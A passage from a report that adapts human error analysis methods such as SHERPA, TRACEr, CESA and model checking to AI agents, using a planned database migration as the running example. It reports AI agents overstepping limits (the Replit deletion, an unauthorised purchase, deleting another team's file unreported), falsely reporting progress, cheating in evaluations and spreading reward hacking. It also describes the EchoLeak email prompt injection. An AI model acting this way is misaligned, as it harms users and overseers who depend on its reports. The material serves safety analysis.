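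The type assigned to a step determines the list of errors to consider, so analysts can miss some errors if the classification is questionable. Salmon and colleagues reprint an analysis of programming a video recorder that classifies setting the start time as communication, whereas Harris and colleagues classify dialling a speed into the autopilot as an action. In both steps, a person enters a number into a machine. If Harris and colleagues had classified the speed setting as communication, they would have had three error modes to consider instead of ten, and none of the three would have led them to identify the error of using the wrong knob. When the type is unclear, checking both lists takes little extra time.

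SHERPA also has no error mode for doing a step twice, so it would not prompt an analyst to consider the duplicate records that repeating the step could create.

### The Human Error Template

The Human Error Template (HET) does include repetition. A European research consortium developed it for certifying airliner cockpits, after a 1996 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration criticised cockpit designs that encouraged mistakes. The developers chose error modes from earlier methods by checking which ones matched errors pilots had made.

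The analyst doesn't classify the steps, and applies the same twelve modes to each:

- not done, incomplete, or repeated
- in the wrong direction, or on the wrong part of the interface
- the wrong task
- too early or too late
- too much or too little
- information misread
- other

The analyst then rates each credible error as low, medium or high for both likelihood and criticality. If both ratings are high, that part of the cockpit fails the assessment and is unsuitable for certification. Otherwise it passes.

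This rule seems too lenient. Harris and colleagues rated the heading-knob error medium for probability and high for criticality. The knobs would pass HET with the same ratings, even though most of the pilots surveyed had confused them. The rule would also pass a database tool that occasionally deleted the wrong database, if nobody expected this to happen often. A safer rule would fail any design with a highly critical error unless the crew had a reliable way to recover from it.

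### Human Error HAZOP

Human Error HAZOP keeps the HAZOP team but uses guide words that Whalley devised in 1988 for human error: not done, less than, more than, as well as, other than, part of, repeated, sooner than, later than and mis-ordered. Whalley's set covers repetition and lateness, which Tew and Bridges's set does not, but it has no equivalent of their "missing".

The team also records the cause of each error. In Salmon and colleagues' example of the same landing, the team used the guideword "other than" to identify the heading-knob error. They listed its causes as the pilot being preoccupied with other landing tasks and "pilot inadequacy", but "pilot inadequacy" is no more useful than "operator error". For two other errors, turning the speed knob too far or not far enough, the team also listed poor control design, which led to a specific proposal for better feedback from the knob.

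Some of the remedies in the example would make an error impossible. One is to design the flaps so that each setting is available only within a certain range of speeds. This would protect the aircraft even if the pilot forgot to check the airspeed.

### Questions about what the operator is thinking

With the Human Error Identification in Systems Tool (HEIST), which Kirwan published in 1994, the analyst works through questions instead of a list of error modes. A typical question is whether the operator could fail to act in time. The questions are in eight groups, which follow the operator from noticing a problem, through collecting information, working out what is happening and choosing a procedure, to carrying it out. Each question is linked to error modes, and the analyst records the error's causes in the system, its psychological mechanism and ways to reduce it.

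Only the last group concerns carrying out the procedure. Another group deals with interpretation, so HEIST is better suited than SHERPA to finding the misinterpreted comparison. Its disadvantage is the time it takes, because the analyst has to consider every question for every step.

A similar method, THEA (Technique for Human Error Assessment), uses questions that can expose faults easily missed in a list of steps. One of its questions is whether the user can satisfy a goal while leaving part of it undone. When analysts applied this question to a video recorder, they found that someone setting up a weekly recording could enter the date and move to the next screen without choosing "weekly", after which the option disappeared. They proposed blocking the next screen until the user had made the choice.

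### TAFEI and the states of the device

The methods above describe the person's actions in detail but include little about the machine. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber see this as a general weakness of error prediction. Their method, Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI), addresses it by modelling the device as a series of states.

Their simplest example is an electric kettle with seven states: empty, filled, on, heating, boiling, off and pouring. The analyst draws a grid with these states along both sides, and each of the 49 cells represents a move from one state to another. A move is *impossible* if the kettle doesn't allow it, *legal* if it is possible and takes the user towards the goal, and *illegal* if it is possible but wrong.

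The grid has seven illegal moves. Going from "empty" to "on" means switching on an empty kettle, and going from "filled" to "pouring" means pouring cold water. Staying in "boiling" is also illegal, because the user has failed to switch the kettle off. The designer then tries to make the illegal moves impossible, for example with an automatic cut-off.

For the database plan, the states could include "copied but not compared" and "application switched over". The agent can move directly from the first to the second, although it shouldn't. A reviewer can find this transition in the grid without working out why an agent would skip the comparison. The company can then block the switch until the comparison has passed.

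TAFEI can reveal only errors that lead to a state on the grid. If the analyst leaves out "new database deleted", no cell will represent deleting the wrong database. Adding states soon makes the grid unwieldy, since 20 states need 400 cells. The analyst also needs a description of how the device behaves. Salmon and colleagues mention a study that found no suitable diagrams existed for Boeing and Airbus aircraft.

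### TRACEr and air traffic control

*Development and application of a human error identification tool* (Shorrock and Kirwan, 2002) describes TRACEr, a method for air traffic control. A feasibility study had tried SHERPA there and concluded that controllers needed their own method.

TRACEr has 23 external error modes, which resemble SHERPA's but include repeated, mis-ordered and extraneous actions. The analyst then identifies which mental function could fail: perception, memory, judgement and planning, or carrying out the action. Another list covers the psychological reasons for the failure.

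If a controller doesn't respond to an alert on the screen, the external error is an omission. If the controller was looking at another part of the display, the failure was one of perception, and a more noticeable alert might help. If the controller saw the alert but assumed it was false, the failure was one of judgement. A louder alert would then do little good, and the company would do better to reduce false alerts.

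Analysts can use the same categories to classify past errors and predict future ones. Britain's National Air Traffic Services did both when it considered letting aircraft fly closer together in airspace where pilots do not have to follow controllers' instructions. One proposal was to cut the minimum vertical distance from 5,000 to 3,000 feet, and another was to cut the minimum sideways distance from five nautical miles to three. Analysts applied TRACEr to 31 incident reports and to simulations, and also used it to predict further errors.

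The controllers liked the three-mile option but found three miles harder to judge by eye than five, because the airways on their radar screens were ten miles wide and half the width gave them a gauge for five. National Air Traffic Services introduced only the vertical change, in December 2000, after a procedural HAZOP and a year of live trials. Shorrock and Kirwan, who worked there at the time, call TRACEr critical to the decision. But a separate model of collision risk supported the same option, so it is hard to tell how much difference TRACEr made.

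### Comparing the methods

The times below come from Salmon and colleagues. They are only a rough guide, because the tasks differed.

| Method | Unit of analysis | Error modes | Causes recorded? | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | A step, classified by type | 24, of which 2 to 10 apply to a given step | Not in later versions | 3 hours' training, or 6 with task analysis; 2 hours 40 minutes for a car radio-cassette player |
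| HET | A step | 12, including "other" | No | 90 minutes' training; 62 minutes for 32 steps |
| Human Error HAZOP | A step | 10 guide words | Yes, in the team's own words | A whole team; an ordinary HAZOP at ICI took about 40 three-hour meetings |
| HEIST | A step | Linked to eight groups of questions | Yes, including psychological ones | Considerably longer than using a list of modes |
| TAFEI | A move between two states of the device | No list; every possible but wrong move | No | 3 hours' training; 3 hours for the radio-cassette player |
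| TRACEr | A step, or an error in a past incident | 23 external modes, plus internal ones | Yes, including psychological ones | No measurements; probably high |

The HET figure amounts to 384 decisions in 62 minutes, or about ten seconds each. The analysts must have dismissed most combinations at a glance, which is reasonable when considering "too much" for an on-off switch but risky when the system is unfamiliar.

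Embrey's original SHERPA included the psychological mechanism behind each error, but later users dropped it. Salmon and colleagues consider TRACEr needlessly complicated. Shorrock and Kirwan answer that analysts can use only the parts they need and stop at the external error if they have no evidence about what the person was thinking.

### Medical devices

SHERPA is still used, particularly for medical equipment. *Predicting and Preventing Human Error*, published in 2025 by Human Reliability, a consultancy that offers SHERPA services, recommends it for meeting two international standards, ISO 14971 on risk management and IEC 62366-1 on usability. Designers can apply it before they have a working device, when changing the order of steps or the layout of the controls is still cheap.

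Hospitals also use SHERPA for procedures. In a chemotherapy department, analysts found 109 potential errors, mostly in carrying out tasks. The consultancy writes that the resulting changes improved patient safety but gives no figures for harm before and after. Investigators in England used SHERPA to study a near miss in which staff had connected the wrong fluid to a patient's arterial line, and identified work pressures that had made the mistake more likely.

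Human Reliability advises device makers to always combine SHERPA with user testing, because the method only predicts errors. When an agent rehearses its plan on a test copy, the company could likewise compare the agent's errors with those predicted on the worksheet.

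## What went wrong versus why: forms and causes of error

SHERPA's error modes describe what an observer could see, and TRACEr adds categories for why an error happened. In 1993 Erik Hollnagel, a specialist in human error, borrowed terms from genetics for this distinction, calling the observable form of an erroneous action its *phenotype* and the cause its *genotype*.

Hollnagel objected that older classifications mixed forms of error with causes. If a list contains both "omission" and "inattention", leaving a valve open while thinking about something else fits both categories. An observer can establish the omission by comparing the operator's actions with the procedure, but has to infer the inattention.

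### Nine simple forms and their combinations

Hollnagel started from a plan and listed the ways a single action can depart from it. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) sets out the nine "zero-order" phenotypes. The examples below come from the database plan.

| Phenotype | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature start | Starting an action too early | The agent stops writes before the maintenance window opens |
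| Delayed start | Starting too late | The agent begins copying with ten minutes of the window left |
| Premature finish | Finishing too soon | The agent ends the comparison after 1,000 of two million records |
| Delayed completion | Finishing too late | The copy is still running when the window closes |
| Omission | Not performing an action | The agent never tests the backup |
| Jump forward | Performing an action that belongs later | The agent switches the application over when it should be copying |
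| Jump backward | Performing an earlier action again | The agent copies the data again after the switch and overwrites customers' new changes |
| Repetition | Repeating the last action | The agent sends the announcement twice |
| Intrusion | Performing an unplanned action | The agent upgrades the database software |

"First-order" phenotypes are combinations that an observer can recognise only from several actions. If the agent switches the application over before comparing the databases, it has skipped the comparison and then jumped back to it, which together make a *reversal*. Several premature starts or finishes make a *time compression*, which would be likely near the end of the window. In a *capture*, several intrusions form part of another routine, as when an agent in the middle of the move begins the usual steps of a software upgrade.

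The other combinations are a run of unplanned actions (*spurious intrusion*), skipping several steps (*jump or skip*), replacing one part of the plan with another (*side tracking*), doing planned actions in an arbitrary order (*place losing*), and going back to do omitted actions (*recovery*). A recovery departs from the plan but may be the best thing to do, for instance if the agent goes back to the omitted backup test before it deletes anything. "Capture" and "place losing" sound like causes, but their definitions describe only what an observer would see.

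The list works best for errors of order and timing. It has no entry for the right action on the wrong object, so if an agent deleted the new database instead of the old one, a reviewer would classify the error as both an omission (the old database is still there) and an intrusion (the plan didn't call for deleting the new one). This is accurate, but SHERPA's "right action, wrong object" is more likely to help a reviewer anticipate the error.

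Bolton notes that people have mainly used the phenotypes for tasks such as detecting errors automatically. This use suits AI agents, because a program can compare an agent's log with its plan and report a missing step without having to explain why it is missing.

### Three reasons for skipping the backup test

James Reason's Generic Error-Modelling System, by contrast, sorts errors by their mental causes. Bolton describes its main use as helping designers remove the conditions that lead to errors. In Reason's system, people can omit a step because they paid too little attention after an interruption, or because they paid too much and lost their place by checking their progress at the wrong moment. Advice to concentrate harder might prevent only the first kind of omission.

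An agent could likewise skip the backup test for quite different reasons:

| Cause | What the log might show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context: after a long job, the plan is no longer in the text the agent is working from | Hundreds of lines of backup output, then the copy, with no mention of a test | Keep the plan in a file that the agent rereads before each step |
| Misread tool output: the backup command prints "verified", meaning only that the file is complete, and the agent takes this for a restore test | A statement that the backup works, citing the word "verified" | Require a count of the records restored |
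| Deliberate rule-breaking: the window is about to close, and the agent decides that the test would take too long | Reasoning that mentions both the test and the time left | Allow more time, and block the copying until the test passes |

The block would help with all three causes, so a company that can install one hardly needs to know which is most likely. It protects least against deliberate rule-breaking, because the agent could restore one empty table and count that as the test.

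### Causes that apply to AI agents

Fatigue and distraction, two standard explanations of human error, don't apply directly to AI agents. An agent may well do worse late in a long job, but rest won't help if the cause is an early instruction dropping out of its context window.

Some causes of agents' errors resemble human mistakes. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who asked for "pagination", meaning numbered pages, and got a page that scrolled endlessly. The agent had misunderstood an ambiguous goal. Other causes are less familiar. For example, an agent may call a tool that it wrongly believes exists. *Sentry* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, groups calls to unsupported tools with calls that have missing or invalid arguments. A call to a nonexistent tool normally fails at once, so it does little harm unless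 the agent then improvises a dangerous substitute.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods for investigating human error. It divides the causes of an incident into system factors (such as training data and the developer's standing instructions), contextual factors (such as an unclear task or a faulty tool) and "cognitive errors", which are failures in observation, understanding, decision-making or carrying out an action. For example, a coding agent adding card payments to a website might overlook an existing part of the code (observation) or build its own card form when a safer ready-made one was available (decision-making).

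These categories are close to TRACEr's mental functions, but Ezell and colleagues define them as observable flaws and do not assume that agents think like people. This is sensible, but applying the categories still requires inference. The paper's case study is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public evidence is not enough to determine whether Copilot failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

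Investigators would need the agent's full log, including its written reasoning. Even the full log may mislead them, since Ezell and colleagues point out that the reasoning an agent writes down is not always what produced its action.

### Sorting the recent taxonomies

Researchers have published many taxonomies of agent failure since 2025, and several repeat the mixture that Hollnagel complained about. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, list ten failure modes. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*, reproduce nine categories from AgentRx, a Microsoft Research collection of 115 failed runs with human annotations. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, derive six from 142 failed runs. Most of the categories fall fairly easily into forms and causes:

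| Taxonomy | Forms | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Stopping too early; failing to stop; repeating steps; calling a tool incorrectly; errors while a tool runs; departing from instructions | Missing information; irrelevant or misleading information; overlooking earlier information |
| AgentRx | Wrong tool; wrong argument or target; breaking a constraint; looping; failing to recover | Misinterpreting the goal; misreading an observation; trusting malicious content; stale or contaminated memory |
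| Song and colleagues | Failing to retrieve needed data; breaking a rule of the domain; not following the user's instructions; running out of turns | Wrong belief about the current state; errors in processing tool output |

The remaining mode from Bi and colleagues is an action that contradicts the agent's reasoning. It is hard to classify because an observer can see it only if the reasoning is recorded.

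When a list mixes forms of error with causes, a single failure can fit two categories. If an agent misreads a server's name and deletes the wrong database, an AgentRx annotator could correctly choose either "misreading an observation" or "wrong target". Label counts would then partly reflect the annotators' habits. Mazaheri and Mazaheri separate the kind of mistake from its impact, such as a privacy leak, but their kinds of mistake still mix forms, such as "wrong argument", with causes, such as "observation misread".

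Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, avoid having to identify causes. They sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 failure modes using observable evidence, not inferred intentions. In one incident, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The agent later admitted acting without permission, which confirms what it did but doesn't establish whether it had lost track of the freeze or disregarded it.

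Tang and colleagues come closest to Hollnagel's separation, recording symptoms and causes separately. They used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. The most common symptom was breaking an explicit constraint (38%), and in 23% of episodes the agent falsely reported its own progress. Both grew as a share of episodes over time, although episodes became less frequent overall.

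The causes are less informative. The most common, at 36%, is failure to follow a clearly received instruction. Tang and colleagues describe this as a residual category, and it adds little beyond the fact that the agent broke the constraint. The cause could not be determined in another 27% of episodes, and in nearly half of those involving faulty code or, separately, false reports. Context loss accounts for only 4%, but some cases may have been counted in the two larger groups.

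This dataset includes only episodes in which the developer objected. If an agent silently skipped a backup test, the episode would probably not appear, because nobody would have noticed.

### Do coders agree more about forms?

If forms are easier to observe than causes, people labelling the same failures should agree about them more often. Most studies measure this with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

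κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two coders who agree on 80% of cases when chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of 0.6. In the table, the figures from Tang and colleagues are plain proportions and the rest are kappas. *When Agents Fail* (2026) covers bugs in agent software, and *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) covers failures from published papers and GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems.

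| Study | Agreement on form | Agreement on cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 0.79 (symptom) | 0.65 |
| *When Agents Fail*, GitHub reports | 0.94 (type of bug) | 0.71 (root cause) |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.74 to 0.93 (failure mode) | Not coded |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, GitHub | 0.65 (type of failure) | 0.71 (source of failure) |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, papers | 0.72 (type of failure) | 0.79 (source of failure) |

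The first two rows fit the prediction and the last two don't, although "source" is only a broad judgement about where the main responsibility for a failure lies. Practice also affects agreement. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, initial agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4. In another part of the data for *When Agents Fail*, agreement on root causes reached 0.95 after the coders repeatedly discussed their differences.

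Some forms of error are also hard to agree on. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. They agreed least on "repeated or stalled progress", with a kappa of 0.37. To apply that label, a person has to decide whether a third search, for example, was pointless or a reasonable retry. A written plan would settle many of these cases. Plan 2 of the database move allows one repeat of the backup after a failed test, so a third backup would be a deviation.

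Finding the step where a run went wrong is also difficult. In *Repair or Resample?*, the three people looking for it all chose the same point in 74% of cases. In *ReCast* (2026), three AI models agreed unanimously on the root-cause step in 766 of 1,496 failed runs (51%). Bi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, the best model they tested without special tools, correctly identified the type of failure only 18% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a company would be unwise to accept one model's diagnosis without checking the log.

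Coders agree more easily on broad categories. The two coders for *Sentry* used just three labels (invalid actions, lack of progress, and reasoning that the evidence didn't support) and reached kappas of 0.82 to 0.89. But a label as broad as "unsupported reasoning" gives an engineer little idea of what to fix.

### When the cause matters

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) argues that sorting failures by symptom can hide their causes. For example, an agent stuck in a loop and an agent that gradually breaks a safety rule might both be labelled "planning failure", although they need different repairs. That label does hide the difference, but it is closer to a vague guess at a cause than to a symptom. Hollnagel's phenotypes would classify the loop as a repetition and the rule-breaking as an intrusion.

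Yu and colleagues' remedy for loops also relies on the form of the error. In one test, an agent calculated a company's average profit correctly, then repeated the calculation until it reached the limit of ten turns. They count three identical tool calls in a row as a loop and propose a supervising program that forces the agent to stop, which can be done without knowing why the loop occurred. Their explanation is that the agent's reasoning no longer matches the actual state of the task, but the evidence for this is weak because the study covered four tasks and seven models, all now old.

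Their criticism matters more when a company wants to prevent a failure, not just interrupt it. Song and colleagues give the example of "incorrect information retrieval", a label that could mean the agent misinterpreted a tool's response, never fetched a piece of data, or misunderstood the task. They traced each failure to the first subtask that went wrong and changed the agent's environment to address it. For instance, when agents made errors in comparing or ranking results, they had the tools do the ranking. Average success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5%, with no change to the agents or the underlying models.

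As with human errors, a reviewer doesn't need to identify the cause of an agent's error until they have to choose a safeguard or estimate a likelihood. If the cause is still unclear then, a safeguard that works for several causes is the better choice. For example, withholding permission to delete a database prevents the deletion whether the error comes from confusion, wrong information or haste.

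### Deliberate deviation

Sometimes an agent knows the rule and breaks it. Britain's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating in its evaluations if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. None of the models was instructed to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in a hacking exercise and then carried them out. This looks more like one of Reason's violations than a slip, whether or not an agent has intentions in the human sense.

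How often agents cheat varies widely between models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of the scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

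The guide words still cover such cases. A reviewer using "other than" would consider whether the agent might delete the wrong file, and one using "skip" would consider whether it might leave out the report. Estimating the probability of these errors is harder. Swain's human error probability divides errors by opportunities, which is reasonable if the next opportunity resembles the earlier ones. An agent that breaks rules to finish a job may test every backup when it has plenty of time and skip the test when time is running out. A low error rate in easy conditions would then be poor evidence of how the agent will behave on the night of the move.

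A reviewer also cannot assume that two agents will cheat independently. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which could see their teammates' work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Suppose one agent does the backup test and another confirms it, and each would cheat 2% of the time on its own. If they acted independently, both would cheat in 1 case in 2,500. If the second agent's rate rises to 44% once it has seen the first one cheat, both will cheat in about 1 case in 114. These figures are only an illustration, because Vaid's agents were not moving databases, but a worksheet that lists the second agent as a separate safeguard could greatly overstate the protection. An ordinary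 program that restores the backup and counts the records would not be influenced by the first agent's cheating.

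## Why errors of commission cannot be listed in full

A reviewer can list every step an agent might skip, because the plan contains them all, but nobody can list everything else the agent might do. Reviewers of human procedures have the same problem, and specialists in nuclear safety have tried several methods for working around it.

### Counting the errors

The database plan has eight steps. Suppose the agent can perform 50 different actions, including those eight, and either completes each step or leaves it out.

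| Error | Number of ways | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Skip one step | 8 | One for each step |
| Skip one or more steps | 255 | 2⁸ − 1 |
| Swap two neighbouring steps | 7 | One for each neighbouring pair |
| Do all eight steps in a wrong order | 40,319 | 8! − 1 |
| Replace one step with a different action | 392 | 8 steps × 49 actions |
| Insert one extra action | 450 | 9 places × 50 actions |
| Insert two extra actions | 112,500 | 45 pairs of places × 50² |

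The first four rows use only actions already in the plan. A program could generate all of these errors, although a team could not discuss 40,319 orders in a meeting. The last three rows depend on what else the agent can do, and their counts rise quickly, with more than 20 million ways to insert three extra actions.

Even these figures are too low for most agents, because few tools offer a fixed list of 50 actions. A delete command, for example, accepts any name the agent types. An agent that can write a script can put any number of commands into a single action, so the list of possible actions has no end.

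Swain and Guttmann count a step done out of order as an error of commission, so some errors of commission can be listed. The ones that cannot be listed in full are extraneous actions and substitutions, where the agent does something else in place of a step. Omissions are also somewhat harder to list than the table suggests, since the agent could copy any number of records short of two million. But those errors differ only in how many records are copied, so a reviewer can cover them fairly well by considering a few different numbers.

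### What the guide words leave open

The guide word "skip" gives one deviation for each step. "As well as" and "other than" refer to open-ended errors, for which the team has to supply the examples.

A team that applies "other than" to "delete the old database" will almost certainly think of the agent deleting the new one. It may not think of the agent deleting the backup, or the account that the application uses to log in. The worksheet won't show whether the team listed every possible wrong action or only the ones it thought of. A completed worksheet is therefore good evidence that the team considered every omission, but much weaker evidence that it considered every error of commission.

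Guide words also need a step to apply to. In the expanded plan, the agent waits a week between the switch and the final check. No step covers that week, so nothing prompts the team to consider what the agent might do during it, even if the agent still has permission to change both databases.

### How nuclear risk assessment deals with commission

Nuclear plants use *probabilistic safety assessment* to estimate how likely serious accidents are and to identify which combinations of failures could cause them. *Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018) reports that most of these assessments treat an operator's response to an accident as either correct or absent. They generally leave out what would happen if the operator did something wrong.

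THERP, Swain's method for estimating error rates, includes some errors of commission, such as choosing the wrong switch from a row of similar ones. But it covers only slips in carrying out a response, and assessors who use it don't usually work out how operating the wrong switch would affect the plant. It also doesn't identify situations that could lead a crew to take a dangerous action on purpose because they have misunderstood what is happening. Swain and his colleagues think these mistakes deserve the most attention, because people are less likely to correct an action they believe is right.

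The set of possible actions is "virtually unlimited", a phrase He and colleagues take from earlier work. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Errors of Commission in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2000) suggests a way to narrow it. An omission leaves equipment as it was, whereas a significant error of commission makes some equipment or function unavailable. Analysts can therefore recognise the important errors by their consequences, which narrows the search because each safety function can be lost in many ways. Reer (2008), in *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission*, found that most of the errors in predictive studies stopped something that was running or prevented something from starting.

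Two later methods search for situations in which a wrong action would look right. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* sets out the first, ATHEANA. Analysts describe how an accident would normally unfold, then look for variations that could mislead the crew, such as a faulty gauge or symptoms that resemble a more familiar problem. ATHEANA calls these variations *error-forcing contexts*. The estimate for each error is

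probability of the misleading situation × probability of the error in that situation.

In an example Reer gives from a Japanese trial, other cooling has failed, and operators are pumping water into the reactor and letting it out through a relief valve. If they close the valve too early, this cooling stops. The analysts gave a 1 in 11 chance that one of three water-level gauges would be faulty, and a 1 in 2 chance that the crew would then close the valve. The combined chance is about 4%, before allowing for the possibility that the crew notices the error and reopens the valve. In another scenario, the crew would be misled only if all four gauges failed, and the estimate was less than 1 in 100,000.

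The estimates depend heavily on expert judgement, and He and colleagues warn that they could vary greatly between experts. The search is probably more useful than the estimates. In an international comparison of methods, the ATHEANA team's descriptions of how crews might fail matched most of the harder cases well.

The second method, CESA, works in the opposite direction, from actions to scenarios. Analysts list the important actions that the plant's procedures call for, identify the systems each action affects, and look for scenarios in which operators could wrongly think the action was required. *The CESA method and its application in a plant-specific pilot study* (Reer, Dang and Hirschberg, 2004) reports a trial at a Swiss nuclear plant. One error identified in the Swiss work was starting a reactor coolant pump while its cooling was impaired, which could make the pump's seals leak. Reer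 estimates the probability of this error at about 1%, partly because the emergency procedure could mislead the crew into starting the pump.

CESA keeps the search manageable by drawing on procedures, which contain a limited number of actions. It can therefore miss familiar actions that are not in any procedure, and Reer advises analysts to look out for these. An agent may have many habits of this kind, such as deleting temporary files or upgrading software before starting a job.

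CESA's approach would help with the database plan. Deleting the old database is correct at step 8, so the reviewer looks for a situation in which the agent would wrongly think it was time to delete it. Suppose staff have a problem on the third day and switch the application back to the old database without telling the agent. Four days later, the agent checks the new database, finds no faults because nobody is using it, and prepares to delete the one that customers depend on. The six-field form would prevent this, because it requires that nothing has connected to the old database for a week. But a reviewer who considered only departures from the plan could easily miss this scenario, because the agent would be following the plan.

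A simpler proposal comes from EDF Energy, which runs nuclear plants in Britain. Its method assumes that the more complex errors of commission can occur only where the operator has to make a decision, so analysts mark those points in the task analysis and examine each one. In a trial, the method was reportedly practical and did not take much effort. In the database plan, the main decision points would be the results of the backup test, the comparison and the final check. This is a sensible place to start, although an agent can also decide to do something where the plan calls for no decision.

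Only four of the 17 organisations that answered He and colleagues' question in 2017 explicitly modelled errors of commission made after an accident had begun, along with their effects. Seven included these errors in their error probabilities but not clearly in the consequences, and six left them out.

### Generating errors by computer

Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, use a computer to do the search. They start with a task model, which is similar to an HTA with its plans. Their program replaces every action in the model with a choice to do the action, omit it, repeat it, or do any other action that the machine's controls allow. The program counts the errors, and once they reach a maximum set by the analyst, it allows only correct actions.

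Without the maximum, the simulated operator could keep making errors indefinitely, and the task model would no longer restrict the operator's actions.

A program called a *model checker* then searches every state that the modelled operator and machine can reach, looking for one that breaks a safety rule. If it finds one, it shows the sequence of events that led to that state.

Bolton and colleagues tested the method on a model of a radiation therapy machine, loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine has an electron mode and an X-ray mode. The X-ray mode uses about 100 times as much beam current as the electron mode and needs a metal spreader in front of the beam to weaken it. The safety rule was that the beam must never fire at X-ray power with the spreader out of place.

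With no errors allowed, the machine was safe in all 1,648 states. With one error allowed, the model checker found a fatal sequence in 44 seconds:

1. The operator means to choose the electron mode but presses "X" instead of "E".
2. The machine moves the spreader into place and sets X-ray power.
3. The operator sees the wrong treatment on the screen, goes back and presses "E".
4. The spreader moves out, but the power takes longer to change.
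5. The screen shows that the beam is ready, and the operator fires it at X-ray power.

The operator noticed the mistake and corrected it properly, but the correction made the machine dangerous. A SHERPA analyst might well have entered step 3 as the recovery and moved on. Finding the danger required following the machine's state as well as the operator's actions.

Bolton and colleagues changed the design so that the beam would not be ready until it reached the right power. The new version was safe with up to four errors.

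Allowing for errors greatly enlarges the search. In an earlier version of the method, which Bolton and Bass describe in *Using Task Analytic Models and Phenotypes of Erroneous Human Behavior*, allowing a single error increased the number of states from 1,648 to 45,290. Bolton and colleagues later found that, on very small tasks, the growth was roughly exponential in the number of errors allowed, and faster when the operator had more actions to choose from. A task with only two actions, 16 available controls and up to eight errors needed more than the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. Today's computers could go further, but exponential growth would soon exceed their memory too. Bolton and colleagues recommend starting with one error and adding more until the model becomes too large.

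The method can be exhaustive because the list of actions is fixed. The radiation operator has five relevant keys. An agent with a command line has no such list, and the method doesn't check any action that the analyst leaves out of the model. It also omits timing errors and simultaneous actions. When the simulated operator reaches a situation that the task model doesn't cover, the model checker stops exploring that path. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that real people would improvise, and most agents would too.

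Another problem is that some results are obvious. If the agent has a command that deletes the live database, the checker will report that a single error can delete it. Bolton and colleagues make a similar point about pilots, who can always crash the aircraft. Analysts can exclude a known error and search for others, but the company still has to address the risk from that command.

### Unrequested actions by AI agents

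In July 2025, the Replit agent deleted a live database, which no step called for and its instructions forbade. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions this alongside a case in which OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's authorisation. The agent that deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's 2026 test had at least been asked to free up space, so its error was closer to the guide words "other than" than to "as well as".

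A team reviewing each step might have missed the Replit deletion, because they would have had to think of it while considering an unrelated task. They would be unlikely to miss it if they started by listing possible harms, since losing the live database would be near the top of anyone's list.

Rabanser and colleagues use a list of this kind to measure how safely agents behave. They define constraints, such as not exposing personal data and not carrying out destructive operations, and have a language model judge whether each run broke any of them. Violations have a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

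1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations).

An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of runs and an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs both score 0.99. Most companies would much prefer the second agent, so they should look at frequency and severity separately. Rabanser and colleagues report both, and keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. The measure still depends on the list of constraints, so an agent that does harm in a way nobody listed could get a perfect score.

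### Comparing the system before and after

Another approach is to specify the changes that should happen and treat every other change as an error. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for 224 tasks on copies of the office services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It records the service's contents before and after each task and lists everything the agent added, deleted or altered. Each change must match one the task requires, apart from details such as timestamps. A single unmatched change reduces the task's score to zero.

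In one task, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other. It fails if it deletes the wrong copy, or if it does everything correctly and then tidies another folder. The main advantage of this method over a list of errors is that nobody had to predict the tidying.

Without documentation for the services, the nine models that Pysklo and colleagues tested passed between 29% and 76% of the tasks. These figures don't measure how often agents make unrequested changes, because an agent also fails a task if it leaves something undone. Stronger models have since come out.

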